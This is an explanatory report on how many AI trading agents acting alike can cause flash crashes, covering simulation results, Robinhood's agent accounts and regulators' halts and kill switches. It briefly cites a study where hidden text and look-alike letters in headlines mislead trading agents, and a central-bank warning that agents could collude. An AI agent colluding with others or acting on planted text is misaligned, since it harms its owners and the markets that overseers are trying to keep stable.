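The market trades one stock, always worth $100 a share, for an hour. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004 in calm conditions and by up to five times as much when the price is volatile. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the time one published trading agent took to reach a decision, with different agents deciding at different moments. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash.

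The value traders' rule roughly predicts each fall. Steady selling pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the sellers sell. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by 200 ÷ 80, or $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6 percent. A program modelled on the 2010 crash, which sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, should lower the price by $9.17, and in the simulation it fell by 9.2 percent.

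Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares in total, but after the headline they sell them within about four minutes, or 500 a second. The same calculation gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated price fell more, by about 9.6 percent, probably because the agents sold in uneven bursts and the resulting price swings reduced liquidity further. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1 percent.

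The headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92 percent of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused one in every run, whichever model the agents used. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost 5.2 percent of their holdings, about $624,000 out of $12 million, mostly to the value traders who bought from them.

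The effect depended on the model recognising doubtful news. When Luna received a copy of a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, it almost always held its shares, usually with a note that the report needed confirmation, and a market of Luna agents did not react. The same report crashed the market in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents.

Agents that sell when prices fall can also deepen a fall that has nothing to do with news. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the average fall caused by the 2010-sized program from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. DeepSeek's reaction to each situation came from only nine answers, so Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random 30 times. The fall stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent in most of the redraws. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9 percent. Luna agents did not deepen the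 fall because they ignored price changes.

### How many agents it takes

The number of agents needed for a crash grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the market. Wang and Saxena made the market two, five and ten times as deep by multiplying the value traders' demand by each factor and dividing the price impact by the same factor. A crash after the headline then took about 600, 1,500 and 3,000 agents. Deeper markets needed slightly more agents relative to their depth, because sales from a larger crowd arrived more evenly, with fewer sudden bursts.

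Other ways of spreading out the selling also raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash. When each agent decided on its own schedule, with one to ten minutes between decisions, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of runs and 600 did so in 97 percent. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did every time.

These numbers are hard to translate to a real share. In the ten-times-deeper market, 3,000 agents would sell $90 million. For the stock in the square-root example, which trades $1 billion a day, the law predicts that selling this much would lower the price by only about 60 basis points. But the evidence for the law comes mostly from orders that traders spread out to limit their impact, and $90 million is almost nine times what that stock normally trades in four minutes. The 2010 fall was about 20 times larger than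 the law predicts, and a similar multiple here would mean a fall of about 12 percent.

The simulated value traders could also be too reliable. They always know the share is worth $100, never run out of money and pay no attention to the headline. Real buyers might hesitate until they knew whether the news was true, so a smaller crowd could cause the same fall. On the other hand, every simulated agent owns shares in the same company, while real investors spread their money across thousands of companies.

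### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena also tested safeguards that run in ordinary software and act without waiting for the language model. The automatic halt blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The hard limit caps each agent's holding and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. The news check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. They also tested a version of the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, unless noted otherwise.

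| Setting | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt accounted for most of the reduction in crashes. With the hard limit alone, the market still crashed in 6 percent of the headline runs, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The news check had no effect on sales that weren't prompted by a headline, and when it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88 percent of runs.

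The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. In the simulation, it begins only if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5 percent either side of its average over the previous five minutes. The agents sold slowly enough for the band to move down with the price. For example, if the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96, just below the price. The pause did start about twice a run during the 2010-sized sale, and it reduced the agents' effect but did not remove it.

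The automatic halt also produces false alarms. In an ordinary hour, the agents' own trades set it off an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents, which trade more. A less sensitive threshold reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour and still kept each fall close to its size without agents.

### AI-managed household portfolios

An hour-long simulation of one share leaves out slower selling across a whole market. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage household savings over years, usually with 3,000 clients. The advisers follow programmed rules instead of running a language model, but Kohli set the similarity of their opinions using the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured.

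Each simulated economy contains 20 large US companies, with returns resampled from actual returns between 1990 and 2022. The price impact of the advisers' trades grows with the square root of their net orders that the market has not yet absorbed, and this backlog shrinks by 5 percent a day. Every day, an adviser forms an opinion of each company and compares the client's holdings with its targets. For half the clients, a rule cuts shareholdings as volatility rises. For 30 percent of clients, a rule halves shareholdings once the account is 15 percent below its peak. Clients also consult their advisers more often after large market moves, and the advisers then trade at once.

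Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trading could push prices down over five days, using the fall that was exceeded only 1 percent of the time. This fall was 62 basis points when advisers managed 1 percent of the market, 141 at 5 percent, and 216 at 15 percent. It grew less than proportionally because price impact follows a square root. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent a year at the highest share, so it would give little warning of such falls.

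The risk rules and rapid trading caused most of the market-wide selling. Kohli compared the AI advisers with older automated ones that had the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The AI advisers' worst-case fall was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as that of the older ones. The gap is uncertain, since the estimate for advisers managing 5 percent of the market was 1.82 ± 0.79.

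In replays of past crises, selling by advisers who managed 10 percent of the market made the 2020 Covid crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. The long decline of 2008 was about 1.5 points shallower, because the advisers sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point.

Reliance on one AI company did not increase market-wide falls. An adviser that prefers one company's shares usually sells another's to buy them, so shared opinions crowd money into particular shares without taking much out of the market. Concentration mattered when one company's model went wrong. Kohli made advisers wrongly pessimistic for five days and measured how far prices fell as a result:

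| Whose advisers were wrong | Peak fall |
|---|---|
| One of ten equally popular providers | 19 basis points |
| A provider with 40 percent of clients | 67 basis points |
| A provider with 80 percent of clients | 105 basis points |
| Every provider | 122 to 128 basis points |

Using several companies' models therefore limits the damage from one faulty model, but does little if all the models read the same false news. Wang and Saxena found the same when they mixed their three models equally. The false headline still crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because all three models sold on it. The mix reduced the 2010-sized fall from 17.3 to 12.8 percent, because Luna did not react to price changes.

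Kohli then tested remedies with advisers managing 5 percent of the market, comparing otherwise identical economies. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Change | Effect on the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Strong random variation in each adviser's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limiting the advisers' combined trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
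| Giving clients different risk thresholds | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The three remedies that worked did not measurably reduce clients' risk-adjusted returns, but random variation in opinions cost clients the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points a year because it made advisers trade far more. Different thresholds worked best when every adviser cut holdings as volatility rose, and slower trading worked best when every adviser sold after losses.

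The percentages are more reliable than the basis points. The worst-case fall was 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another, although the two sets appear to have the same settings. The simulation includes other investors only through the price-impact formula, so nobody buys when the advisers sell too much or sells ahead of them. In a version where liquidity dried up faster in a crisis, one of three simulated economies collapsed without the remedies, while all three stayed stable with them.

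### What decides whether agents steady a market

In Ross and colleagues' market, the accuracy of the shared information determined whether adding agents made prices better or worse. But accurate information is not enough when market depth is limited. Wang and Saxena tested true news that cut the share's value by 8 percent, to $92. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price to between $82 and $83, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. The agents judged the news correctly but lost money because they all sold at about the same time.

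Careful order sizing by each agent would not have prevented this. One agent's 300 shares lower the price by only 12 cents in a calm market, so selling them all at once is reasonable for an agent acting alone. Some models can size larger orders well. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), models that reason step by step traded almost in proportion to the market's depth, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano earned 96 percent of the highest possible profit. But an agent that can judge its own effect on the price may have no information that 399 others are about to sell. The price depends on their combined sales, which only a broker, an exchange or a regulator could see and limit.

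Moving limits out of the model helps only if they don't make the agents all sell together. Kohli's risk rules already work without the model's judgment, and they cause most of the selling. Wang and Saxena found a larger effect when they replaced their hard limit with a stop-loss that sold automatically once an agent had lost 3 percent. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half because each sale pushed other agents past their loss limits.

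Such selling can run away because each fall in price can trigger more sales. If a 1 percent fall triggers sales that lower the price by another 0.2 percent, those sales trigger a further 0.04 percent fall, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 percent. If each fall triggers another 0.8 times as large, the total is 5 percent. If each triggers one at least as large, the selling continues until the agents have nothing left to sell. In Kohli's market, each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, which usually keeps the selling from running away. In Wang and Saxena's market, liquidity shrinks as the price swings, so each wave of sales can lower the price more than the last.

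A limit that stops an agent from trading avoids this, but the agent's owner keeps the shares. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, keeping them was the better outcome even after true bad news, because the price settled within 0.1 percent of the new value. But the share's value fell only once, and the test lasted an hour. Owners of AI shares in October 2026 faced weeks of further losses, and a halt that kept them from selling could have been expensive.

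## What is known about AI agents trading real money

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a few hundred agents acting on one false headline were enough to cause a flash crash. Far more agents than that can already trade with real money. The clearest public figures come from Robinhood, a US brokerage app whose customers held more than $250 million in October 2026 in accounts that AI agents can trade. That is tiny next to the US stock market, but more than ten times the capacity of the 20-basis-point edge in the square-root example.

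### Four kinds of software

People use "AI trading" for several kinds of software that make very different decisions:

| Software | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | How to split and time an order that someone else chose | The program that sold futures in the 2010 crash |
| Signal model | Which prices it expects to rise or fall | A statistical model fitted to past returns |
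| LLM adviser | What to recommend to a person, who makes the trade | A chatbot that rates a headline |
| LLM trading agent | What to buy or sell, and it sends the order | An agent with its own brokerage account |

Surveys of AI use reveal little about how many orders come from language models, because a hedge fund whose analysts summarise company reports with a chatbot and one that lets a model send orders could both report using AI. Surveys of safeguards have the same limit. Wang and Saxena cite one by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72 percent of US banks lacked either a way to shut off an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures, but that figure doesn't show how many of those banks let a model trade.

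A trading agent's popularity on GitHub, where programmers share code, is also a poor guide to whether it trades real money. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars there, but Wang and Saxena checked the seven academic designs with published code and found that none could send an order to a market. They name some products that do handle real money, including RockAlpha and Composer, which manage investors' capital, and Nof1.ai, which serves ordinary investors.

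Professional traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in saying so, but the point about relationships is plausible for large bond trades, where a dealer's price can depend on who is asking. Relationships matter much less for someone buying $200 of a well-known share through an app, which is where agents have spread.

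### Robinhood's agent accounts

In late May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets authorised software use outside data and services. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money its owner deposits there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reports that an agent can follow a strategy with that money without a person approving each trade.

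Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, and Robinhood (2026) reported over 150,000 on 29 September. That was equivalent to about half a percent of the company's 28.7 million customers at the end of September (Pawar, 2026, *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*).

The same announcement introduced agents that work inside the Robinhood app and need no technical setup. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes watching a demonstration in which the user chose among two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The user could then give orders in plain English, such as "buy $200 of Ford shares", or ask for a strategy that runs overnight.

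An agent that buys $200 of Ford on request or rebalances a portfolio to fixed proportions is not using an informational edge. A Robinhood executive told Bloomberg at the launch that some early users were using agents for that kind of rebalancing. The in-app agents also ask their owners to approve each trade by default, which makes them closer to advisers unless the owners turn that setting off. The number of accounts is therefore an upper limit on how many language models were choosing and placing trades by themselves at Robinhood, and the real number could be much lower.

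Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes this as agents "transacting", but the tools include dozens of sources of market data, so an agent that looks up a price presumably adds to the total without trading. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 uses a day each, which is believable for software that keeps checking prices but not for small investors placing orders.

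Other companies offer similar access. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public, eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which announced its version in June. It doesn't include the older brokers Schwab and E*TRADE. Adding up the number of customers with agents at each company would count anyone with agents at two of them twice.

### The money behind the accounts

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the company's 27 October earnings call that customers held $250 million in agent accounts. He added that use and trading were both accelerating, according to a Chinese transcript (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Every agent account starts empty, so customers chose to move all of that money in. Robinhood customers held $396 billion in total, about 1,600 times as much.

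At 150,000 accounts, the average balance would have been about $1,670, or lower if customers kept opening accounts in October. The average Robinhood customer has about $13,800 on the platform, so most people seem to be giving agents a small part of their savings.

The agents' assets also roughly limit their trading volume. Investors trade roughly a trillion dollars of US shares on a normal day. If every agent bought and sold its whole account once a day, the agents would trade $500 million, or about 0.05 percent of that. Most accounts probably trade far less.

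Options could make the effect larger. An option to buy 100 shares of a $50 stock might cost $200 and gain $50 for every $1 the stock rises. The dealer who sold it will usually offset the risk by buying about 50 shares, worth $2,500. Robinhood's agents can trade options, and if they put all $250 million into options like this one, dealers could buy about $3.1 billion of shares, which is still only 0.3 percent of a day's trading.

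Agents whose trading is small relative to the whole market can still use up a single edge. By the square-root law, an edge's capacity is proportional to the stock's daily trading. The table shows how many average agent accounts, each putting all its money into the edge, would use it up in the earlier example, where the edge is 20 basis points and daily volatility is 2 percent.

| Daily trading in the stock | Capacity of the edge | Average accounts needed |
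|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $22.5 million | 13,500 |
| $100 million | $2.25 million | 1,350 |
| $10 million | $225,000 | 135 |
| $1 million | $22,500 | 14 |

If each agent put only a tenth of its account into the trade, it would take ten times as many agents. In the most heavily traded stock, nine in ten of the agents would have to act on the same headline, compared with about 1 percent in the $10 million stock. The edge in small companies is usually larger than 20 basis points, but their volatility and trading costs are also higher.

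In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, 400 agents together held $12 million of one stock. About 7,200 average Robinhood accounts hold that much in total, so to reproduce the crash, one account in twenty would have to be fully invested in the same company and sell within minutes. Owners who approve each trade by hand would spread those sales over hours.

### What could make the accounts act alike

Price may push many customers towards one model. Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and charges for the other models. In the quiz by Begin and colleagues, the correlation between copies of one model was much higher than between different models, so making one model free could matter more than the number of models on offer.

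The agents can also buy the same data. Robinhood sells data subscriptions from outside companies for $5 to $30 a month and promises that they will give agents "an even greater edge". One $8 subscription tracks emerging social media stories about thousands of US stocks. Every subscriber's agent could receive an alert about the same small company at about the same time, and the table shows how few agents it would take to use up the profit.

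A $10 monthly data subscription costs $120 a year, so the average agent account would have to earn an extra 7.2 percent a year to cover it. A $1 million account would need an extra 0.012 percent. This fixed cost favours large investors, however cheap the language model is. Customers who keep subscribing despite the cost would add to the crowding in trades that lose them money.

Roberts asks what would happen if agents began to confer and moved together into or out of an asset. Copies of one model that read the same alert could move together without conferring.

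### Live contests and track records

Live trading avoids a serious problem with tests on past data, which is that the model may remember the outcomes from its training. In *Profit Mirage*, a study that Ren and colleagues review, trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent once the test moved past the end of their training data. Several public arenas now let agents trade live, some with real money and some with simulated money.

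Paper trading cannot measure capacity, because simulated orders don't move prices. Trading real money in a small account reveals very little more, and an agent that did well with $10,000 might earn nothing with $10 million.

Short records are also poor evidence of skill. Suppose an agent earns 10 percentage points a year more than an index fund on average, and that this lead typically varies by 20 points from year to year. Over three months, its expected lead would be 2.5 points, with a standard error of 10 points. It would beat the fund about 60 percent of the time, compared with half the time for an agent with no skill. The expected lead would take 16 years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

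Contests also pick the winner after the results are known, which can make luck look like skill. If ten agents with no skill traded independently for three months under these conditions, the best of them would typically finish about 15 percentage points ahead of the index fund, which would look impressive to anyone who saw only that agent's record. The losers' results and the winner's performance in a new period help show whether the winner had skill.

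More trades help distinguish skill from luck only if they are separate bets. If ten agents each guess at random on 100 independent trades, there is about a 25 percent chance that at least one is right 60 times or more. An agent that buys ten AI chip companies on the same morning has made closer to one bet than ten. If it holds such shares through a boom, the fair comparison is with a fund that owns similar shares.

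Ren and colleagues note that AI companies update the models they host, so the version an agent now runs on may not be the one that earned its early returns. A single day can also change a year's return substantially. *Adversarial News*, another study in their survey, found that altering one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.70.

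Crowdfund Insider says there are several examples of agents beating the market, and cites a draft paper from January 2026, *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. According to its subtitle, the paper shows that an agent's forecasts predict stock returns. Profitable trading requires good forecasts, but they don't show how much profit would be left after thousands of customers had placed the same orders.

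### Thin markets

Agents should reach the limits of an edge first in markets with few other traders, such as prediction markets. Their contracts pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 percent.

Suppose an agent correctly believes that a company has a 70 percent chance of beating a revenue target. The market offers 500 contracts at 60 cents, 500 at 63, 1,000 at 66 and 1,000 at 69. The agent could buy all 3,000 for $1,965, little more than the average Robinhood agent account holds, and expect $2,100 back, a profit of $135 before fees. If a thousand agents made the same estimate and shared the contracts equally, each would expect to earn 13.5 cents.

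Robinhood is adding contracts on companies' earnings per share, revenue and other results, the numbers a language model would look for in a company filing. Robinhood's event-contract business grew about sevenfold in a year, and trading rose by roughly another 10 percent in October. Those totals cover many contracts, and a popular one on an election could have a much deeper market than one on a small company's revenue.

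Some profits in these markets require no forecast. If one exchange sells a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens for 55 cents, and another sells the opposite contract for 42 cents, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar. The trader makes 3 cents a pair until the cheaper offers on either exchange run out. Any program that can compare two prices can find the gap, so the fastest one gets it. The Ethereum bots in the *AIDA* study compete for similar gaps.

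Crowding is less dangerous in event contracts than in shares. A trader who pays in full and holds the contract until it settles doesn't need to find a buyer, so a crowd of such traders doesn't have to sell at once. Traders who borrow could still be forced to sell together. Event contracts, unlike shares, also settle on a known date with a definite outcome, so anyone who has the agents' trades could measure how often the agents were wrong together.

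Shares trade thinly outside normal hours. Robinhood already lets customers trade hundreds of stocks and funds around the clock from Sunday evening to Friday evening, and it plans to add weekends. Most company news in Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample came out when the main market was closed. If a stock trades 1 percent of its usual volume overnight, the $22.5 million capacity in the example would shrink to roughly $225,000. An agent that traded immediately on a Saturday headline would find the fewest other traders, while its rivals were reading the same news.

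### Positions that nobody adds up

No published figure shows how much of any stock AI agents at different firms collectively hold. A broker knows what its own customers' agents own, but not what agents at other brokers own. An AI company that supplies models to several brokers could see many of the questions but may not learn which answers led to trades. Exchanges see the orders, and according to Ren and colleagues, the official record of orders shows what an agent ordered but no longer shows why.

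Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026 Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about agents at registered brokers, including some on correlated trading decisions. Answering those would require every broker to record, in the same way, each agent's positions, the model and version behind them, and whether a person approved the trades. It would also require data on the borrowing behind each account and the rules each agent follows for selling. Borrowing matters because agents without debt could wait out a fall in price that would force indebted agents with the same shares to sell.

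## Rules and tools for overseeing correlated AI trading

Today's trading rules don't require anyone to add up the positions that AI agents hold at different firms. Regulators wrote most of those rules after breakdowns, usually one firm's faulty order or one sudden fall in prices. Official work on the different problem of many individually sound orders going the same way has so far produced speeches, surveys and an experiment.

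### Rules written after earlier failures

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, and the next year US exchanges adopted a market-wide trading halt. It did not take effect on 6 May 2010 because prices recovered before the fall reached the 10 percent trigger. The current version stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, unless it is nearly the end of the trading day. At 20 percent, trading stops until the next day. The 7 percent halt took effect on four days in March 2020.

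In 2010 many single shares traded at absurd prices while index futures were already recovering. US exchanges responded with the Limit Up-Limit Down rule, which started in April 2013. It pauses trading in a share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. For most of the day, the band is 5 percent either side for large companies and 10 percent for most smaller ones. Wang and Saxena simulated the version for large companies. Regulators designed the rule for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., not for the thin overnight trading that some brokers now offer.

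Trading pauses can interfere with one another. When prices dropped at the opening on 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which dealers had trouble valuing while some of the underlying shares were not trading.

The SEC's market access rule of November 2010 deals with individual firms. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Knight Capital, a large US broker, violated the rule on 1 August 2012. Its faulty software made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case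 it brought under the rule.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, go further. A firm must tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm, test each program before using it, cap the price and size of its orders, watch its trading as it happens, review its systems every year and have a "kill" function that cancels all its unfilled orders at once. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, but they did not prevent an accident on 2 May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. UK regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in 2024.

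A kill function only cancels orders that haven't been filled. Knight's losses came from trades that had already gone through, and the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares after it stopped the software.

### Why every firm can pass its own checks

Suppose the 400 agents that sold on a false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulated market were spread evenly over twenty brokers. Each order is for 300 shares, worth $30,000, from a customer who owns them. It is within credit limits, and its price and size look normal. One broker's twenty agents sell 6,000 shares in about four minutes, or 25 a second. This selling lowers the price by about 31 cents under the simulated value traders' rule. Even a risk manager who added up all the firm's orders would have no reason to step in. Selling through all twenty brokers lowers the price by $6.25 by the same calculation, and by about $9.60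 in the simulation.

Testing has the same gap. A firm can check how its program behaves in a replay of last month's market, but the replay doesn't include the other nineteen brokers' agents reacting to the same headline.

Price pauses respond to everyone's combined orders, because the price reflects them. But the pauses start only after the price has moved, and mostly apply to one share at a time. Many agents selling at once could push 100 AI-related shares, like those hedge funds sold in October 2026, down 4 percent in five minutes without triggering a pause in any of them, and the S&P 500 would fall by less than 4 percent. The news might justify such a fall, so it isn't obvious that anyone should stop it.

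Under British law, the Treasury can designate a technology company that supplies many firms as a "critical third party", which brings it under the oversight of financial regulators. The regime deals with service failures, and an AI model that works perfectly but gives 100,000 customers the same wrong opinion would not count as one.

### What supervisors have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, has been concerned about AI trading for several years. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an outside member of the committee, asked whether firms' use of AI models could threaten stability. He feared that programs trading on value could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated", and that programs reading the flow of orders could learn to amplify shocks (quoted in Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*).

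In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as something to watch, and said the Bank would normally raise a concern first with the firms involved and then with regulators. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the earlier one described conditions at the time, while the later one was about what could happen.

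The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, and recommended stress tests built around AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She pointed to scenario analysis and simulations of when AI traders might herd, and wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. She also confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties, though the committee wanted the main AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026.

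In her June speech at a European Central Bank conference, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that agents that react alike to the same trigger could amplify a crisis. Supervisors must therefore ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what many models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything agents do.

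The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* explains why this is not yet urgent. Trading firms use their more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, partly because they cannot reliably predict what the systems will do or test them for fast-changing markets. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee expects firms to rely on these systems more directly if they start to beat older models in tests. That could happen at many firms at about the same time, since they would all be testing the same few models.

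A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises most UK trading firms, gives some idea of the pace. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results, published in October:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
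| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover every kind of work, from customer service to fraud checks, so the share of firms whose agents trade is presumably much smaller.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Its main concern was cyber-attacks and breakdowns. On trading, Business Quarter reports that the committee thought automated decisions could speed up movements of money even if each system did what its owner intended, and that safeguards should grow as agents gain authority. The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important work limited.

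Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators from the G20 countries. In June 2026 the board consulted on twelve sound practices for adopting AI, covering matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. These practices apply to individual institutions, so a firm could follow all twelve and still hold the same shares as its rivals.

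US authorities have done less about agents that trade alike. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on the prediction tools that brokers and advisers use with customers, but the rule concerned conflicts of interest, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. The House Democrats' questions to the SEC in June 2026 did cover correlated decisions, but the Democrats are in the minority and cannot compel answers.

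### Halts and kill switches

The tools under discussion have very different standing:

| Tool | Status | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Price pauses for single shares and the whole market | In force in the US | Exchanges |
| Order limits at each firm | In force in the US, EU and UK | Brokers and trading firms |
| Testing and a kill function at each trading firm | In force in the EU and UK | Trading firms |
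| Practices for adopting AI | Guidance from the Financial Stability Board | Financial institutions |
| A limit or stop on trading if AI models go wrong | A possibility that Breeden has raised | Undecided |
| Tests with simulated agents | Under study | Central banks |

A halt gives people time to check a headline and gives buyers time to arrive. Among the safeguards that Wang and Saxena simulated, an automatic halt on the agents' orders did the most to prevent crashes. But their simulated agents sold at fixed frequencies, so they couldn't hurry to sell before the halt began, as real sellers can. An owner who needs cash today has a reason to sell at once when the market approaches a halt, and each such sale brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derived it in a theoretical market, where a halt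 narrowed the day's price range but raised volatility and made prices more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it.

In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in the main index and closed it for the day at 7 percent. On both 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5 percent, and after the market reopened, the fall reached 7 percent within minutes. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who waited out the pause risked being unable to sell before the market closed. In the US, the next threshold after 7 percent is 13 percent, and the market did not reach it on any of the four days in March 2020 when it fell far enough to trigger the first. This suggests that wide gaps work better, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

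AI agents might strengthen the magnet effect, since a language model trained on the exchange's rulebook can work out how close a halt is. A halt with an unpredictable threshold would be harder to anticipate, but it would leave owners unsure when they can trade.

It is unclear who would control a kill switch for AI trading. An AI company could cut off one model, but the *AIDA* study of outages suggests that bots already running would carry on. A broker could stop only its own agents. An exchange could stop everyone's agents, but it would need a way to identify their orders. If those orders had to be labeled, an owner could avoid the label by having the model write a fixed program and running that instead.

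Such a switch also stops agents that would have bought. In Wang and Saxena's tests, Gemini often bought after a fall, and in Zhang's record of live calls, three models recommended buying as markets fell. If the switch stops the agents but not professional trading firms, those firms can buy cheaply from anyone who still has to sell. Ross and colleagues found that agents with accurate information kept prices closer to value, so a switch triggered by mistake in normal times would make prices less accurate until the agents could trade again.

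### Limits on each account

Software outside the model can block an order however strongly the model reacted to a headline. But a limit that forces the account to sell can make a fall worse, as in Wang and Saxena's market, where a stop-loss turned a fall into a collapse. Brokers who lend to their customers already impose something similar to a stop-loss when they force a sale.

A cap on how much of an account can go into one company takes effect earlier and causes no forced sales, provided it applies only to purchases. With a cap of 10 percent, it would take about 72,000 average Robinhood agent accounts, instead of 7,200, to hold as much of one stock as the agents in the simulated crash. The larger number is nearly half of all the agent accounts Robinhood had reported. The cap is a minor restriction for owners, since spreading money over ten companies is sensible anyway. It would not stop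 a crowd of agents from selling small amounts of stock in a hundred companies at once.

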